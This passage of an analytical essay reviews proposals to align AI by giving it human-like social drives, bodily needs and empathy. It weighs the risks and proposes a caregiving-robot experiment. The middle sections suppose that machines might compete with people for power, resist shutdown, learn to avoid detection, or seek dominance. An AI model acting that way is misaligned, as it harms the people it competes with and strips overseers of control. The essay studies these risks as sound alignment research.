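Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a brain, hopes to give AI the link between innate drives and care for others that humans have. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into two parts. One learns from scratch during a person's life. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that make eating rewarding when we are hungry and make pain unpleasant. Some of these drives also give rise to compassion, friendship and spite. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how the social drives operate and put an edited set into AI, probably without the ones behind rage or the lust for power.

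A machine with such drives would get its compassion from its reward function, which software could have without getting hungry or having to keep a battery charged.

Byrnes thinks upbringing also matters, but can't replace the drives. Some chimpanzees raised in loving human families have grown up to maul someone. Experience would still influence what a machine with human-like drives came to value. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of someone who takes pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses, which might be because they love the films or because the cool older children at school admire it.

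Minai, who would also give machines animal-like drives, puts more weight on upbringing. He would train a machine in stages, matching the moral lessons to its abilities, much as people house-train a puppy before its behaviour becomes too complicated. He wants the values so deeply embedded that the machine would find violating them intolerable. He admits that this could still fail under stress or bad influences, as it does in people. Byrnes also worries that a machine that keeps learning may eventually drop its childhood habits for whatever suits its drives in the wider world.

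Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued in 2022 that researchers should study how individual people come to care about things. Evolution shaped people's values indirectly, by setting up a learning process that forms each person's values from their experiences. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane without evolving a bird, and AI researchers might similarly be able to copy the relevant kind of learning without copying our evolutionary history. Some people care for animals far weaker than themselves, which shows that at least one process can produce such concern.

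This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine can't care because its ancestors never lived in groups, but it doesn't show which parts of human learning are essential. If Byrnes is right, a machine without the social drives could have the same experiences as a kind person yet learn to want something quite different.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests more hopefully that no special drive is needed. For instance, an agent that has burned its hand might learn to dislike the sight of any burned hand, including someone else's. But other people's burns don't hurt it, so with more experience it might learn to ignore them. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents learned to predict their own rewards and still didn't help their partners. However, they received their partner's state as a separate input, so they had little opportunity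 to confuse it with their own.

### Competition, shutdown and cruelty

A machine that needs electricity may compete for it with people who need it. If it gave a person's hunger a weight of 0.5, it would count its own twice as heavily. If both were at 40 and only 20 units were available, it would keep them for itself. Minai himself lists dominance-seeking among the drives that can develop from self-preservation.

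The machine might also resist being shut down. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* acknowledges this risk but argues that a machine able to reshape the world without a stake in it may be more dangerous. The paper suggests that a vulnerable machine might accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities.

A machine without needs can be dangerous, as Bostrom's sand-counter shows. It already has a reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from counting, and giving it a need would add a second reason. Shared vulnerability also doesn't guarantee shared priorities, since two people dying of thirst may each want the same small bottle of water. Threats don't solve the problem either, because a machine that expects to be shut down for misbehaving may learn to avoid detection, as Crable points out.

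Designers could, however, give a machine hunger without a fear of shutdown. Suppose its only reward is relief from hunger, and shutdown brings no separate penalty. At its set point, D₀ is zero, so its future rewards can't total more than zero, which is also what it gets if someone switches it off. A well-fed machine would therefore have no reason to resist shutdown, though a hungry one would have a reason to eat first. The agents proposed in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* would have a reason to resist even when well fed, because they would value having options and shutdown would take all of them away.

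The other main objection is that people have bodies, needs and empathy, and still commit massacres. This is also a problem for Cruz's argument that embodiment brings a shared morality. In the formula's terms, people seem to give strangers a low weight and enemies a negative one. An agent with a weight of −0.5 would gain 1,400 by taking 20 units from a partner at 40 and throwing them away. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* connects compassion and dehumanization to a single drive, which he calls "sympathy reward".

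Byrnes replies that developers need not copy all of human nature. He thinks the brain circuits behind compassion are separate from those behind enjoying other people's misfortune, so developers may be able to strengthen compassion and remove the enjoyment, though he expects side effects. Developers could also try to make the machine give everyone equal weight, which evolution never made humans do. They would then have to keep those weights from changing as the machine learned. Byrnes also worries that competition would favour more selfish machines.

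If the proposal did work, people might also have obligations to the machine. A machine that really minded running out of power could suffer, and its owners would have to consider that before making it vulnerable for their own safety.

### A test beyond toy worlds

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* calls for research on how agents with different bodies interact and what happens when they compete. Experiments that separate the effects of needs from those of coupling would also help. Yoshida and Man could not do this because all their agents had needs.

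Researchers could train four versions of a robot to look after an elderly woman, first in a detailed simulation and later in a real home. One would have needs, such as a battery to keep charged and joints to protect. Another would have no needs, but its reward would depend partly on how she was doing. The third would have both the needs and this reward, and the fourth would have neither. All four would get the same training in household tasks.

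The researchers would then change the situation. They could give the robots with batteries a solar panel, so they no longer depended on the household for power. They could let each robot switch off the camera that shows it her face. They could bring in a visitor with Parkinson's disease, whose face moves little even when he is in pain. Finally, someone would press the stop button while each robot was busy.

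If needs contribute to care, the robot with both needs and coupling should look after the woman and her visitor better than the robot with coupling alone. If needs mainly compete with care, the robot with both should do worse, especially when power is short. If a vulnerable body is enough by itself to produce care, the robot with needs but no coupling should go on helping after it gets the solar panel, even when helping is to its disadvantage and brings no reward. If a coupled robot switched off the camera when the woman was in distress, its earlier help was probably an attempt to relieve its own discomfort.
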